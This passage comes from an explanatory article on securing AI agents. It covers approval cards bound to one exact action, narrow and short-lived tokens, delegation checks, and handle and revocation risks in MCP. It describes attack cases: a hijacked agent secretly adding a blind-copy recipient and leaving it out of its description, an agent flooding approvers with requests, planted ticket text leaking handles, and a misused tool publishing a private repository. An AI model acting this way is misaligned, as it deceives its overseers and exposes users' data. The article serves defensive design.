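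The method also works only within one company. South considers existing OAuth standards adequate for agents that stay within one organization's systems but doubts that they are adequate for agents that work across several. Developers of go-between servers commonly write their own code for logging in to the service behind the server, and browser agents completely bypass controls designed for programs. Private users also have no administrator. For consumer services, South still relies on the ordinary consent screen and asks for clearer descriptions of the permissions.

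### Approvals that show the exact action

If a person has to decide, the decision depends on who writes the question. An agent that has read the ticket might ask, "May I fetch the report needed for this ticket?", which accurately describes the task as the agent has interpreted it. A more useful question would name server M, say that the user has never connected to it, and list the account and permissions involved.

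Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions for an approval that protects the user. An attacker who has taken over the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must apply to exactly one action. They borrow the second condition from European payment rules, which tie a payer's security code to the amount and recipient, so changing either invalidates the code.

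Their test system puts a gateway on a separate machine, out of the agent's reach. It handles a tool call *q* in five steps.

1. The gateway rewrites *q* in a standard form, Canon(*q*), which contains the action and its details but none of the agent's explanation. It stores the result.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the stored description, *h* = SHA-256(Canon(*q*)).
3. It builds an approval card from the description. The agent's explanation may appear, but only in a box marked as untrusted.
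4. If the user approves, a passkey on the user's phone signs a message that commits to *h*.
5. The gateway checks the signature and carries out the stored action, once.

In one example, the user asks the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and omits it from its description of the action. The researchers showed the request to 15 current language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card, which listed both recipients.

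With the card, these models caught 98 percent of all the attacks, up from 30 percent without it. But they also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled an attack, though Kodathala and colleagues attribute most of those refusals to placeholder text in their test material. The researchers also found that some agent software in 2026 didn't always bind an approval to the action it then carried out.

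A hostile agent that flooded the approver with requests still got one approved in 45 to 60 percent of trials with a simulated person. Signing on a second device brought no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own machine, although that display offers less protection if an attacker controls the machine. All the approvers were either programs that imitated people or language models, so the study can't show how often a real user would read the card.

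Such a card could break the login chain at the second link, before the client connects to M, or at the third, before the client opens the consent page. But a gateway shows a card only for actions that its policy marks as sensitive, so the user never sees one if adding a server isn't among them.

If M's authorization server redirects the browser to H, the gateway also can't display the request for access to the user's documents, because it detects only the login at M. The request first appears on H's own page. A user who refuses the unfamiliar server is safe, but if the user accepts it, H still needs to show a clear consent screen and the client still needs to check the issuer.

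### Narrower and shorter-lived tokens

If everything else fails, the attacker has a token for H. Limiting the token reduces the harm at the fourth link, where someone uses it against the user, but doesn't prevent the attacker from getting it.

Two limits are available, the token's permissions and its lifetime, and a rough calculation shows how they interact. Suppose that the token gives access to *N* documents and lasts *L* seconds, and that the attacker's program copies *r* documents a second. The attacker gets at most

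min(*N*, *r* × *L*)

documents. Take *N* = 2,000 and *r* = 10. The program needs 200 seconds to copy everything, so cutting the token's life from an hour to five minutes saves nothing. If the token covers only a folder of 20 documents, the loss is 20 in either case. Against theft of data, then, narrow permissions usually do more than a short life. A short life is more useful against an attacker who wants to stay, for instance to read each new document as it arrives, but only if the attacker didn't get a refresh token as well.

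Tool servers often request more access than they need. The NSA guidance cites the GitHub MCP server, whose users gave it access to all their public and private repositories. Researchers showed that a misused tool could then read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. Microsoft, quoted by Dhamsania, warns against granting "full mailbox access where read-only would do". It issues short-lived tokens with few permissions, even for traffic inside its own network.

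Someone must choose an agent's permissions before it starts work, when nobody knows exactly what it will need. A token that grants too few permissions interrupts the task, so developers tend to ask for more. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) object that a token's contents stay fixed once the authorization server has issued it, while the agent's task and circumstances change. They propose checking each request against a delegation, a record of who gave the agent what authority and on what conditions. A user might let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, or read a mailbox only from inside the company's network. If the agent hands part of its work to another agent, the second agent must have narrower authority than the first.

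Under such a scheme, the user's delegation for the ticket could cover only the ticket, and H would refuse a request for other documents even with a valid token. An attacker who used the token from outside the company's network would also fail the network condition. Ibrahim and Li support the design with proofs and running-time measurements, which don't show how well it holds up against attacks. H would also have to evaluate the conditions each time, and someone would still have to turn the user's request into a delegation, as with Hossen's gate.

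A long task can also outlast its token, and the client then needs a refresh token or another login. MCP leaves token management largely to developers. According to the NSA guidance, the protocol doesn't specify how tokens are renewed, revoked or protected against reuse, and it only recommends that they expire.

The July revision also introduced handles in place of sessions. A handle is a string that a server can give the agent to refer to stored state. It passes through the conversation and can work like a credential, though it isn't a token. Kale warns that planted text in a ticket could expose a valid handle to an attacker. A short token lifetime wouldn't help if the server accepted the handle from anyone, so the server has to check on every request that the handle belongs to the caller.

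Revoking the token is the quickest remedy after a mistake, but it works only if the software detects the change. Dhamsania advises developers to fetch credentials for each call. A server that loads them once at startup can keep using the copy in memory after someone revokes the original.
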